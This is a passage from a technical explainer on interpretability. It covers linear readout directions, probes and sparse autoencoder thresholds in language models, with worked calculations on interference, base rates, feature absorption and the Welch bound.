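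Wu and colleagues measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a random passage with the concept scores higher than a random passage without it, so guessing gives 0.5. They also tested steering, which means adding a direction to the activations to bring the concept into the model's output. They rated the results from 0 to 2. The averages over the four layers were:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
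|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Logistic regression | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature chosen using the training labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Word counts, without the model's activations | 0.914 | – |

The difference of means and logistic regression were equally good at detection, to within statistical error. The SAE features did much worse when chosen by their descriptions, but Wu and colleagues closed most of the gap by using the training labels to choose the feature. Both versions read the feature from an encoder row, so the main weakness was in matching features to concepts. Wu and colleagues partly blamed the automatically written descriptions.

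The benchmark is limited as a test of readout directions, because a classifier that only counted words came within 0.03 of the best methods. Many of the concepts must therefore have been recognisable from vocabulary alone. The ranking of methods changed little when Wu and colleagues made positive examples rarer by adding 3,600 negative ones, which left about 1% of the examples positive.

The steering scores fit the distinction between the two kinds of direction. Steering adds a vector to the activation, so it should work better with an estimate of the feature direction, and the difference of means scored more than twice as high as logistic regression. But one direction can do well at both tasks: Wu and colleagues trained a single direction for both, and it scored 0.938 on detection and 0.543 on steering. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the low ranking of SAEs for steering, but doesn't challenge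 the detection results.

Sadeghi and Becker found a much larger difference in detection. They tested whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B represented the truth of an answer and the positivity of a restaurant or business review in a way that a readout direction could detect. At one layer of each model, they varied the constant added to C, which moved the readout direction from strongly corrected to the plain difference of means. On held-out texts, the best corrected directions had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. Detection was best when the constant was about equal to the average variance per dimension.

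In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for detection was. For truthfulness, the best direction for detection had only 21 to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means when both disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. For sentiment, it steered about as well as the difference of means, so the gap in steering effect depends on the concept.

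The two studies don't necessarily conflict. AxBench compared passages about a concept with mostly unrelated passages, so the two groups' average activations are probably far apart. True and false answers to the same questions are much more alike, and much of the variation within each group comes from the questions' topics, so a correction that suppresses this variation can help more. Sadeghi and Becker also had more labelled texts for estimating the correction, including 1,000 reviews for sentiment.

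A correction that helps on one set of texts can add error on another. Suppose a researcher estimates the readout direction for feature 1 from texts that contain feature 2 but never feature 3. With little noise, the result will be close to (1, −0.75). On new texts that contain feature 3, the reading falls by 0.75 for each unit of feature 3, while a projection onto w_1 doesn't change. This may help explain why Marks and Tegmark (2023), cited in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), found that the difference of means held up better than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts.

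The difference of means also tends to be more repeatable than logistic regression weights. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) estimated directions from separate parts of a dataset and measured the cosine between them. The cosine was higher for differences of means in all eleven comparisons, which covered four models. In the clearest English case, it was 0.79 for differences of means and 0.33 for logistic regression. However, in four of the comparisons the uncertainty was too large to rule out no difference, and the researchers had chosen the layers where differences of means agreed best.

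A readout direction can be good even when independent estimates of it have low agreement. In the example with 72 texts per group, two independent estimates would have a cosine of about 0.42, but either one would separate present from absent features by about six standard deviations. Agreement matters more when a researcher wants to know which direction the model uses for a feature. For detection, a better test is how well the readings separate new texts, ideally ones that differ from the training texts in the same ways as the texts the researcher will eventually read.

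## Setting the threshold between absent and present

A readout direction gives a number for each text, and a researcher who wants a yes-or-no answer has to decide how large that number must be for the feature to count as present. In the running example, with 50 active features in 4,096 dimensions, readings centre on 0 when the feature is absent and on 1 when it is present, with a standard deviation of 0.11 in both cases. For rare features, a threshold somewhat above 0.5, the halfway point, makes fewer mistakes than one at 0.5.

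### When a threshold can separate the two groups

Vompa states that a single activation has an error-free threshold only when the largest reading among the absent features is below the smallest reading among the present ones. Any value between the two then works. Since the smallest present reading depends on the weakest active feature, the condition requires active features to have a minimum strength as well as low interference.

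Suppose the model in the example represents 100,000 features. On a typical input, the highest of the 99,950 absent readings is about 0.48, because the highest of so many readings is usually more than four standard deviations above the mean. The lowest of the 50 present readings is about 0.76. A threshold of 0.6 would therefore classify all 100,000 features correctly. A threshold of 0.5 is less safe, because at least one absent feature has a reading above it on about one input in four.

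Researchers more often follow one feature across many texts. A threshold then avoids all errors only if every text without the feature gives a lower reading than every text with it. Normal distributions have no upper or lower limit, so with enough texts the two groups of readings will overlap, and the researcher has to decide which errors to accept.

### How rarity moves the threshold

With 50 of 100,000 features active at a time, the average feature is present on one input in 2,000. Consider a rarer one, present on one input in 10,000. Before anyone looks at the reading, the odds are 9,999 to 1 against the feature being present. A reading r changes those odds by a factor called the likelihood ratio, which is the probability density of r if the feature is present divided by its density if the feature is absent. For normal distributions centred on 1 and 0 with the same variance σ², this is:

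exp(−(r − 1)² / 2σ²) / exp(−r² / 2σ²) = exp((r − 0.5) / σ²)

Here σ² is 50/4,096, or 0.0122. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the probability that the feature is present:

| Reading | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the feature is present |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.01% |
| 0.60 | 3,600 | 27% |
| 0.65 | 220,000 | 96% |
| 0.70 | 13 million | 99.9% |

A reading of 0.5 is equally likely either way, so it leaves the probability at one in 10,000. The fewest errors come from placing the threshold where presence and absence are equally probable. If p is the share of inputs with the feature, this threshold is:

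t = 0.5 + σ² ln((1 − p) / p) = 0.5 + 0.0122 × 9.21 = 0.61

When 100 of a million inputs have the feature, a threshold of 0.5 gives on average about three false positives and almost no misses, while a threshold of 0.61 gives about 0.015 false positives and 0.02 misses.

The higher threshold matters more to a researcher who checks all 100,000 features on every input. Expected false positives per input fall from about 0.3 to about 0.0015, but the threshold misses about two in 10,000 present features, up from one in 400,000. For a feature of average frequency, the best threshold is 0.59, so using 0.61 for every feature loses little accuracy.

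Rarity causes more trouble when the groups are closer together. Suppose the standard deviation were 0.2, which puts the groups five standard deviations apart. With a threshold of 0.5, a million inputs would give about 6,200 false positives and 99 correct detections, so more than 98% of positive results would be wrong. The threshold that minimises errors is now 0.87, which reduces the false positives to about seven but misses 26 of the 100 inputs that contain the feature.

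This calculation treats a miss and a false positive as equally bad. If a miss were 100 times as bad, the researcher would subtract ln 100 from the logarithm in the formula, and the threshold in the original example would fall from 0.61 to 0.56.

### Calibrating a threshold on real activations

The formula needs the feature's strength, the size of the interference and the base rate, and a researcher seldom knows all three. It is usually safer to set the threshold from measured readings:

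1. Subtract the mean activation from every activation, or fit an offset to the readings.
2. Choose how to normalise the activations, and keep to it.
3. Collect readings on texts without the feature.
4. Choose a tolerable false-positive rate, and set the threshold at the reading that only this share of those texts exceeds.
5. Count the misses on texts with the feature.

Subtracting the mean removes any constant shift. In the earlier example, a shared component added a shift of 2, which would have put nearly every absent reading above 0.61. The mean should come from ordinary text or from texts without the feature. If half the texts contained the feature, subtracting their mean would also subtract half of the signal and centre the absent readings on −0.5.

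Normalisation affects which errors increase when an activation contains unusually many active features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) trained SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and multiplied all the model's activations by a single constant. RMSNorm instead rescales each activation separately. Suppose a text has 200 active features instead of 50. With a single constant, the average reading of a present feature stays the same, but the spread of absent readings doubles. This raises the false-positive rate at the 0.61 threshold from about one in 67 million to one in 360. With separate rescaling, the spread of absent readings and the false-positive rate stay the same, but the average reading of a present feature halves, so about 85% of present features fall below the threshold.

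The texts "without the feature" must lack it. Suppose a researcher uses unfiltered texts, one in 10,000 of which has the feature, and sets the threshold for a false-positive rate of one in 100,000. The highest one in 100,000 readings then all come from texts with the feature, so the threshold is about 1.14 and misses 90% of those texts. The researcher could catch this mistake by looking at the texts with the highest readings before setting the threshold.

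The false-positive rate should be well below the base rate. For a feature present on one input in 10,000, a false-positive rate of 1% means about 100 false positives for every correct detection. The acceptable rate also depends on the number of features. The largest SAE of Templeton and colleagues had 34 million features, of which about 12 million were active at least once in a sample of ten million tokens. If each of those 12 million had a false-positive rate of one in a million, a typical token would have 12 false activations, compared with the fewer than 300 features that were active on an average token.

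Verifying such low rates takes a lot of text. If a threshold gives no false positives on n independent texts, the researcher can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. Confirming a rate below one in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 texts with no false positives.

Fitting a normal curve to a smaller sample takes less work, but a rare neighbouring feature can make the result badly wrong. Suppose another feature has a cosine of 0.5 with the readout direction and is present at strength 1 in one text in 1,000. It barely changes the measured standard deviation, but it raises the false-positive rate at a threshold of 0.61 from about one in 67 million to 1.5 in 10,000, which is more than the share of texts that contain the feature being read.

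The final step is to test the threshold on texts that the researcher did not use to choose it or the direction. These texts should include weak examples as well as obvious ones, because a threshold of 0.61 misses about 85% of the cases where the feature appears at strength 0.5. The researcher has to repeat the calibration when the kind of text changes.

### How networks and SAEs apply a threshold

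Networks can apply a threshold with a ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Adding a negative offset, or bias, before the ReLU raises the threshold above zero. With a bias of −0.61, every reading below 0.61 becomes zero, but a true reading of 1 becomes 0.39 and a true reading of 2 becomes 1.39. Multiplying by a constant could correct either value, but not both.

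The small networks of Elhage and colleagues learned negative biases to discard small interference. In their loss formula, a negative bias reduces the error from false readings but adds error by lowering true ones. In the pentagon of five features, each direction has a cosine of 0.31 with its two neighbours. If one feature is present at strength 1 and there is no bias, each neighbour has a false reading of 0.31, and the total squared error is 0.19. The other two features have negative readings, which the ReLU removes. With directions of length 1, the best bias is about −0.21, which lowers the false readings to 0.10, the true reading to 0.79 and the total squared error to 0.06.

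SAEs with ReLUs also shrink feature strengths because their training usually penalises the sum of those strengths (an L1 penalty). A lower strength reduces the penalty even when it makes the reconstruction worse. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, illustrate this with a single feature of true strength 1. If the SAE outputs strength f, its loss is (1 − f)² + λf, where λ is the weight of the penalty. The loss is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2, so with λ = 1 the SAE outputs half the true strength.

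The gated SAE of Rajamanoharan and colleagues uses one calculation to determine whether each feature is present and another to estimate its strength, and applies the sparsity penalty only to the first. The two calculations use the same readout direction with different scales and offsets. They found that this removed the shrinkage. At many of the sites they tested, in models of up to seven billion parameters, gated SAEs also needed only half as many active features as ordinary SAEs for a comparable reconstruction. Correcting the strengths of an ordinary SAE without changing its directions gave only a small part of the improvement, so gated SAEs had apparently also learned better directions.

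A gated unit with a shared readout direction is equivalent to a JumpReLU, a function that sets readings below a threshold to zero and passes higher ones unchanged. With a threshold of 0.61, readings of 1 and 2 stay at 1 and 2. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with this function, gave each feature its own threshold, and replaced the L1 penalty with a fixed penalty for every active feature, whatever its strength. Training adjusts each threshold until passing a reading exactly at the threshold improves the reconstruction, on average, just enough to offset the penalty. Base rates affect where the threshold settles, because passing interference that resembles a rare feature doesn't usually improve the reconstruction.

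*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses JumpReLU and learns a separate threshold for each feature. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) extends gated units to features that can have negative strengths. Each feature has one threshold for positive readings and another for negative ones, and counts as absent when its reading falls between them.

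TopK SAEs (Gao et al., 2024) keep the K largest readings on each activation and set the rest to zero. They have no fixed threshold, so whether a reading passes depends on the other features. If K is 50 and a text has 20 active features, 30 absent ones also pass, with readings as low as about 0.24. If the text has 80 active features, the SAE discards 30 of them, and the cutoff is about 0.96.

The ranking has an advantage when a shared component shifts all the readings on a text by about the same amount, because the shift doesn't change their order.

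Learned thresholds can also end up at the wrong value. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes training SAEs with random noise added to the readings before the cut. The JumpReLU version had a target of 256 active features but ended up with 122 and 203 at the two highest noise levels. The noise pushed readings below the thresholds faster than training could lower the thresholds. TopK kept the number of active features fixed by design.

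Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations from Google's Gemma 2 9B at least as well as gated and TopK SAEs with the same average number of active features. Human raters found the features of all three about equally interpretable. These results are only indirect evidence about thresholds, because reconstruction quality doesn't measure false positives or misses. Measuring those would require knowing which features were present.

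### What weak readings mean

People usually name an SAE feature after the texts on which it is most active, so the name may not fit the texts on which it is weakly active. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues tested features of a one-layer model that were tied to recognisable sets of tokens, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. At each activation strength, they calculated how likely the tokens were to belong to the set.

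This method doesn't work for abstract features, so Templeton and colleagues had a language model, Claude 3 Opus, score about 1,000 activations for each of four features by how well the text matched the feature's description. It rated the texts with strong activations as highly consistent with the descriptions. For the Golden Gate Bridge feature, nearly all of the strongest activations were on references to the bridge. Some of the weaker ones were on references to similar bridges, other monuments and related tourist attractions.

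The forum post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* drew a less favourable conclusion from the same ratings. It pointed out that at the Golden Gate feature's median activation, the rater had judged the text irrelevant to the bridge. It also estimated, by eye from a graph, that the name fitted fewer than 10% of the activations. The ratings cover only four features, which Templeton and colleagues chose because they were easy to interpret, and all four came from ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty. The ratings don't establish how often weak readings match the label in a typical SAE, or in one with learned thresholds.

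Base rates alone could produce this pattern. Suppose an SAE reads the feature in the running example through a ReLU that cuts off at 0.3 instead of 0.61. About 0.33% of texts without the feature would pass, while only 0.01% of all texts contain it. About 97% of the activations would then be interference, and so would the median activation, although almost every reading above 0.7 would be correct. Rajamanoharan and colleagues note that ordinary SAEs tend to have many weakly active features because they lack a separate threshold, and that removing these might close part of the gap with gated SAEs.

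However, random interference would produce weak activations on unrelated texts, and some of the texts that weakly activated the Golden Gate feature were clearly related to the bridge. The feature may be weakly present in those texts, for example when a passage about San Francisco suggests the bridge without naming it. Or the label may be too narrow, and the feature may represent something like famous landmarks and activate most strongly on the Golden Gate Bridge.

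Interference can also raise the reading on related texts. If the model has a separate feature for another bridge, and that feature's direction overlaps with the Golden Gate direction, texts about that bridge will have a higher reading. A rater who sees only the text cannot tell whether the cause is interference or a label that is too narrow.

Each explanation can be tested. To check the label, a researcher can write a new description from texts sampled across the whole range of activations and see whether it predicts the readings on other texts better than the old one. To check for interference, the researcher can subtract the contributions of the other active features, provided their directions and strengths are known well enough. If interference caused the reading, it should largely disappear. If the feature is weakly present, the reading should remain after the subtraction and rise as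 the text is edited to make the property more prominent.

How to treat weak readings also depends on the use. The post gives the example of shutting down an AI whenever a "code error" feature is active. A low threshold would stop the AI far too often, while a high one would let some errors through. In the comments, the author suggests hiding readings below about half of a feature's maximum, which would remove most of the doubtful ones. But Templeton and colleagues rated only texts on which the feature was active, so their ratings cannot show how many real cases this cutoff would miss. To find out, the post proposes searching a large body of text for the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and recording how strongly the feature responds each time.

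## How overlapping directions make the reading wrong

In the running example, small random overlaps mostly cancel, but a single large overlap shifts the reading the same way every time. The neighbour from the last section has such an overlap, with a cosine of 0.5 between its direction and the readout direction.

### Neighbours that add and neighbours that subtract

When this neighbour is present at strength 1 and the feature is absent, the readings centre on 0.5, and about 15% of them pass the threshold of 0.61. At strength 3, the neighbour adds 1.5 to the reading, so nearly every text that contains it passes, usually with a higher reading than a text that contains the feature itself.

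A neighbour with a cosine of −0.5 causes false negatives instead. When both features are present at strength 1, the readings centre on 0.5, and about 85% of them fall below the threshold. When only the neighbour is present, the reading is about −0.5, which causes no error, and a ReLU sets it to zero.

False positives from a neighbour tend to share a subject. A histogram of the raw readings may also show an extra hump. If the neighbour is present on one text in 1,000 and the feature on one in 10,000, the neighbour's hump at 0.5 is about ten times as large as the feature's hump at 1. False negatives are harder to notice, because researchers usually look at the texts with the highest readings. To find them, a researcher needs texts known to contain the feature and should check those with the lowest readings first.

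A narrow choice of comparison texts can hide false positives. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues searched for single neurons that respond to compound terms such as "prime factors" but not to either word in other pairs. Reading one neuron is the same as projecting onto a direction with a single nonzero entry. Many neurons passed this test almost perfectly, but on a wider range of text they also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. For one of them, 16 of the 20 strongest responses in ten billion tokens were to German words beginning with "Schönhe".

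Adding up the activations of several such neurons gave a much better reading. The sum of three neurons separated "social security" from nearly everything else in the data, because that phrase activated all three and most other phrases did not.

### Two features at opposite ends of one axis

The smallest case of an opposed neighbour is the pair of features that share a single number, h = f_1 − f_2. Applying a ReLU to h gives a reading for feature 1, and applying it to −h gives one for feature 2:

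| Features present | h | Reading for feature 1 | Reading for feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Feature 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last row is wrong. Shi and colleagues measure these readings by R², the share of a feature's variance that the reading explains. A perfect reading has an R² of 1, and always guessing the average gives 0. If each feature is present independently with probability p, the ReLU reading has an R² of 1 − p/(1 − p), which is 0.99 when p is 1%.

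Without the ReLU, R² is never above one half. The best linear prediction of f_1 is p + h/2. With p at 1%, this is 0.51 when only feature 1 is present, 0.01 when neither is, and −0.49 when only feature 2 is. Multiplying h by 1 instead of ½ would give the right strength for feature 1, but about −1 on texts with only feature 2. The two kinds of text are equally common, so the best multiplier is halfway between 0 and 1. Making the features rarer doesn't help, because both kinds of text become rarer at the same rate.

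The same result follows from the variances. The R² of the best linear prediction is the squared correlation between f_1 and h, which equals the variance of f_1 divided by the variance of h. The variance of h comes from two equally variable features.

This linear prediction still detects the feature very well. With any cutoff between 0.01 and 0.51, errors occur only when both features are present, and the AUROC is 0.995. An R² near 0.5 combined with a nearly perfect AUROC and strongly negative readings on some texts suggests an opposed feature.

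### Three directions in a plane

Overlap can also destroy information completely. Shi and colleagues give an example with three directions in two dimensions, 120 degrees apart, an arrangement that Elhage and colleagues observed in their small trained networks:

w_1 = (1, 0), w_2 = (−0.5, 0.87), w_3 = (−0.5, −0.87)

Each pair has a cosine of −0.5. The projections onto the three directions, before any ReLU, are:

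| Features present at strength 1 | Onto w_1 | Onto w_2 | Onto w_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Features 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is present, a ReLU removes the two negative readings and the remaining reading is exact, whatever the feature's strength. When two features are present, each is read at half its true strength. A threshold of 0.61 would miss both, but a threshold of 0.25 would detect them.

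When all three features are equally strong, their directions cancel and the activation is the same as for a text with none of them, so no decoder, linear or nonlinear, can tell the two texts apart. Adding the same amount to all three strengths never changes the activation, so strengths of 3, 2 and 2 give the same activation as 1, 0 and 0.

If each of three features is present independently in 1% of texts, exactly two occur together in about three texts in 10,000, and all three in one in a million. A researcher would be unlikely to encounter the second problem by chance, but could find it by editing a text. Starting with a text that contains only feature 1 and adding the other two one at a time would lower feature 1's reading from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0, even though feature 1 is still present.

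### Why a low linear score does not prove absence

A low score from a linear probe can therefore mean that the activation lacks the information, as when all three directions cancel, or that the information is there in a form the probe cannot use, as with the two opposite features.

Prieto and colleagues found many examples of the second kind in their network trained on lists of words from Wikipedia passages. The network compressed 10,000 words into 800 dimensions. With an R² of 0.5 as the standard, a purely linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words. A further 4,073 words met the standard only with a nonlinear decoder. Linear readings alone would have suggested that the network had lost thousands of words that a nonlinear decoder could recover.

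The network's own decoder applies fixed projections, then an offset and a ReLU, so scoring readings after a threshold would avoid much of this mistake. But a threshold is not always enough. Suppose that, when present, feature 1 always adds 1 to a single number and feature 2 always adds 2. The sum is then 0, 1, 2 or 3, and it determines exactly which features are present. Feature 1 is present when the sum is 1 or 3, but no single threshold separates those values from 0 and 2.

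A researcher can train a small nonlinear probe on the same activations and see whether it does much better. If it does, the activations contain the information, but a sufficiently powerful probe may compute the feature from other information in the activation. This is one reason Gurnee and colleagues favour very simple probes.

### What rarity does and doesn't fix

Gurnee and colleagues distinguish alternating interference, where one of two features is present, from simultaneous interference, where both are. If two independent features are each present with probability p, exactly one is present with probability 2p(1 − p), and both with probability p². These are 18% and 1% when p is 10%, but about 2% and 0.01% when p is 1%. As features become rarer, alternating interference becomes less frequent roughly in proportion, while simultaneous interference becomes negligible much faster.

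The benefit to a model of representing a feature is also proportional to p. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that simultaneous interference mainly determines whether a model puts features in superposition, because it is the only kind of interference whose harm, relative to this benefit, depends on how rare the features are. Two-word phrases don't interfere in this way, since at most one can end at a given token.

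Interference is also harder to correct when both features are present. Suppose features A and B overlap by 0.5 and each has strength 1 when present. The reading for A is 0.5 when only B is present, 1 when only A is, and 1.5 when both are. A threshold can separate 0.5 from 1, but a ReLU still gives a larger output when both features are present than when only A is.

Alternating interference can keep a detector's precision (the share of positive results that are correct) low however rare the features are, if the neighbour's reading passes the threshold. For example, if a neighbour passes whenever it is present and is exactly as common as the feature, half of the positive results are false, whether each feature is present in one text in a hundred or one in a million.

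### Features that usually occur together

The p² calculation assumes that features are independent, but "Christmas" and "December" often appear in the same passage. According to Gurnee and colleagues, small trained networks avoid overlap between correlated features because these features are often active together and would interfere with each other. Prieto and colleagues found that a network can instead use the overlap.

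Each of the 1.6 million training samples covered a block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. The correct output was 1 for each word in the sample and 0 for every other word.

Prieto and colleagues compared the output for a word in real samples with its output when it was the only word present. For "Beatles" and the band members' surnames, R² was above 0.5 in real samples but near zero when each word was alone. If interference were only noise, the output should have been better for the words alone. Related words improved the output for "Beatles" in 81% of the samples that contained it.

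"Christmas" on its own produced an output of only about 0.2, and words such as "December" and "day" raised it towards 1. In every sample that contained "mbar", a unit of air pressure, related words such as "barometric" also raised the output.

Correlated words vary together along relatively few directions, so this arrangement lets the network store most of what distinguishes one passage from another without giving each word its own direction. In their experiments, the network used this arrangement more when it had few dimensions or when training penalised large weights. The pairs of correlated features in earlier experiments had no such shared structure.

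A simple calculation shows how the same overlap can help on familiar texts and cause errors on others. Suppose a feature adds only 0.6 to its own reading, while each of two related features adds 0.5, and the threshold is 0.8:

| Features present | Reading | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The feature and one related feature | 1.1 | Correctly detected |
| One related feature | 0.5 | Correctly rejected |
| The feature alone | 0.6 | Missed |
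| Both related features, without the feature | 1.0 | False positive |

If almost all the texts on which a researcher tests the threshold fall under the first two rows, the detector seems nearly perfect. The other two rows show what happens when a text activates a combination of features that is rare in those tests.

The errors in Prieto and colleagues' network were mainly misses. Its negative offsets suppressed most false positives when related words appeared without the word itself, but they also lowered the output when the word appeared in an unusual context. The circular arrangement of the months also helped, because their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancelled when all twelve appeared together. Prieto and colleagues note that interference will line up less well with the signal if correlations differ from those in training, but they did not test the network on deliberately unfamiliar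 combinations.

A practitioner can check for this dependence by keeping the feature in the text and removing the features that usually appear with it. If the reading for "Beatles" drops sharply when the other references to pop music are removed, it came mostly from those references. The position of a direction also doesn't guarantee that its feature can be recovered accurately. Words that the network could barely recover, with an R² below 0.3, still clustered sensibly with related words.

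### General features that go silent

Some specific features always occur with a more general one, which can also occur without them. For example, every token "short" starts with S, but most tokens that start with S are not "short". In SAEs, the general feature often stops responding when the specific one is present. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this failure feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*.

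Chanin and colleagues first reproduced this effect with four features along orthogonal directions in 50 dimensions, so the original directions didn't overlap. One feature was present on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the features were independent, an SAE with four learned features recovered all of them perfectly. They then made one of the rarer features appear only when the common one was present. The SAE feature for the common one now responded only when the rarer one was absent, so it missed a fifth of the inputs containing the common feature.

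An SAE can combine a general and a specific direction in one feature because doing so reduces the sparsity penalty. Let w_g be the general direction and w_s the specific direction, each with length 1. When an input contains both features at strength 1, two separate SAE features would have a total strength of 2. A single SAE feature along (w_g + w_s)/√2 reconstructs the same activation with a strength of 1.41, so the penalty is smaller.

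The general SAE feature must then switch off on those inputs, or the reconstruction would contain w_g twice. A readout direction of w_g − w_s does this, giving 1 when only the general feature is present and 1 − 1 = 0 when both are. Lowering the threshold cannot recover these cases, because the reading is the same as when the general feature is absent.

Chanin and colleagues found the same behaviour in an SAE for an early layer of Gemma-2-2B. One SAE feature seemed to detect tokens that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines precision with recall (the share of real cases it detects), was 0.81. But the feature did not activate on "short", although a logistic regression probe on the same activations detected the S and the model could spell the word.

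Another SAE feature, for variants of the word "short", responded instead. Its direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of the main feature's cosine, but its activation was about five times as large, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe direction. Removing this feature reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than removing any other. When Chanin and colleagues first took out the feature's component along the probe direction, removing the rest no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore still using the "starts with S" information, which the SAE had made part of the "short" feature.

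They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly released ones, and changing the SAE's size or sparsity did not eliminate it. Absorption can also be partial. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, describes general features that still respond weakly while more specific ones make up the difference. A researcher who discards weak readings as interference would miss these cases too.

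The usual symptom of absorption is high precision with low recall, but an overly broad label is another common cause. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a detector that seems to miss cases may represent something narrower than its label, such as French nouns instead of French. To distinguish the two causes, a researcher can list the examples that a probe detects and the SAE feature misses. If absorption is responsible, the misses should cluster on specific words or topics that have their own SAE features, whose directions include part of the general direction.

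### New combinations of known features

A probe for one feature can also depend on which other features occur with it in the training texts. With the three directions in a plane, suppose every training text contains either features 1 and 2 or features 2 and 3, all at strength 1, and a researcher uses the difference of means to build a probe for feature 1. The probe is w_1 − w_3, which gives 1.5 on the first kind of text and −1.5 on the second, so a threshold of zero classifies every training text correctly.

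On a new text with features 1 and 3, the probe's reading is zero, which doesn't show whether feature 1 is present. Feature 3 counts against feature 1 in the probe because the two never occurred together in training. Projecting onto w_1 would have worked, giving 0.5, −1 and 0.5 on the three kinds of text.

This mistake would still have happened if the directions had been orthogonal, but more varied training texts could then have corrected it completely. When features outnumber dimensions, there may be no readout direction that works for every combination of features.

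In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial data. They gave each active feature a random strength between 0 and 1 and mixed the features into fewer dimensions along random directions. The task was to predict whether the first feature's strength was above 0.5. In training, whenever this feature was active, the other active features came only from the first half of the list. In the test, it was always active, and the others came only from the second half.

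With up to 500 features, a linear probe was right on about 83% of the new combinations. A nonlinear decoder that estimated all the feature strengths together reached 92% with directions learned from the data and about 97% with the true directions. The activations therefore contained much more information about the first feature than the probe extracted. Classifiers that used SAE features had no consistent advantage over the probe.

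The SAEs did poorly mainly because they had learned the wrong directions. Using those directions in the joint decoder instead of the SAE's own encoder didn't improve the results much. More training data didn't fix this, although it helped the other method learn its directions. That method's results also got worse as the number of features grew, and at the largest sizes they were worse than the probe's.

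These tests were harder than detecting a sparse feature in a language model. The probe had to distinguish strengths just below 0.5 from strengths just above it. The layers were also crowded. In one experiment, ten of 100 features were active at once in 47 dimensions, so √(k/d) was 0.46, compared with 0.11 in the running example. At that level, even random overlaps would cause considerable interference.

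Barin-Pacela and colleagues also compared the methods on Gemma-2-2B activations, using eight text-classification datasets. The joint decoder averaged 95.8%, the linear probe 95.6% and the SAE 94.6%. But the test texts came from the same distributions as the training texts, and no public benchmark withheld known combinations of concepts, so we cannot tell from these results whether real models have the same problem.

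A practitioner would see high accuracy on ordinary held-out texts and a sharp drop when a concept appears alongside others it wasn't paired with in training. Randomly splitting one dataset into training and test texts won't reveal this drop, because both sets contain the same combinations. To test a French detector trained on news and recipes, for example, a researcher could leave all the French recipes out of training, keep the English ones, and then check whether the detector still recognises French in recipes.

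## How many features can be active before the readout fails

A linear readout fails once enough features are active together, even when the features are unrelated and their directions are spread out as evenly as possible. The number of active features it takes depends largely on whether the readout has to work on typical inputs or on every possible combination of features.

### The overlap that no arrangement can remove

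The lower limit on the average squared overlap given earlier is the Welch bound, which Lloyd Welch published for sets of signals in 1974. The proof uses the frame operator S, the sum of w_j w_jᵀ over all m feature directions, each of length 1:

1. The d eigenvalues of S add up to m, because each direction contributes 1.
2. If d numbers add up to m, their squares add up to at least m²/d.
3. The squares of the eigenvalues also add up to the sum of (w_i · w_j)² over all i and j.
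4. The m cases with i = j contribute 1 each, so the other m(m − 1) cases contribute at least m²/d − m.

Dividing by m(m − 1) gives:

average squared overlap ≥ (m − d) / (d(m − 1))

For 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, this is the typical overlap of 0.0153 given earlier, which random directions almost match. The largest overlap, called the coherence, must be at least as high as the typical one. For random directions it is much higher, with a cosine of about 0.1 among five billion pairs.

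The bound on the typical overlap rises slowly as a layer stores more features, from 0.0110 for 8,192 features to 0.0153 for 100,000. It never exceeds 1/√d, or 0.0156.

Using readout directions that differ from the feature directions doesn't help much either. Borobia and colleagues prove the same limit for the overlaps v_i · w_j between readout directions and other features' directions, provided that every v_i · w_i is 1. From this they derive a minimum error. If 50 randomly chosen features out of the 100,000 are active at strength 1, any linear readout has a root-mean-square error of at least 0.108. Projecting onto random feature directions gives 0.110, so a better choice of directions could reduce the error by only about 2%.

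### The number active matters more than the number stored

If 500 features are active in the running example instead of 50, the interference has a standard deviation of √(500/4,096), or about 0.35. A threshold of 0.5 is then only 1.4 standard deviations above zero, so about 7,600 of the inactive features pass it, along with about 460 of the 500 active ones.

A higher threshold reduces the false positives but causes more misses. The table gives the expected number of errors per input when all 100,000 features are equally common. The best threshold is the one that minimises the total number of errors:

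| Active features | Standard deviation | False positives at 0.5 | Misses at 0.5 | Best threshold | False positives at best threshold | Misses at best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.11 | 0.3 | 0.0001 | 0.59 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 69 | 0.07 | 0.67 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| 200 | 0.22 | 1,200 | 2 | 0.80 | 14 | 37 |
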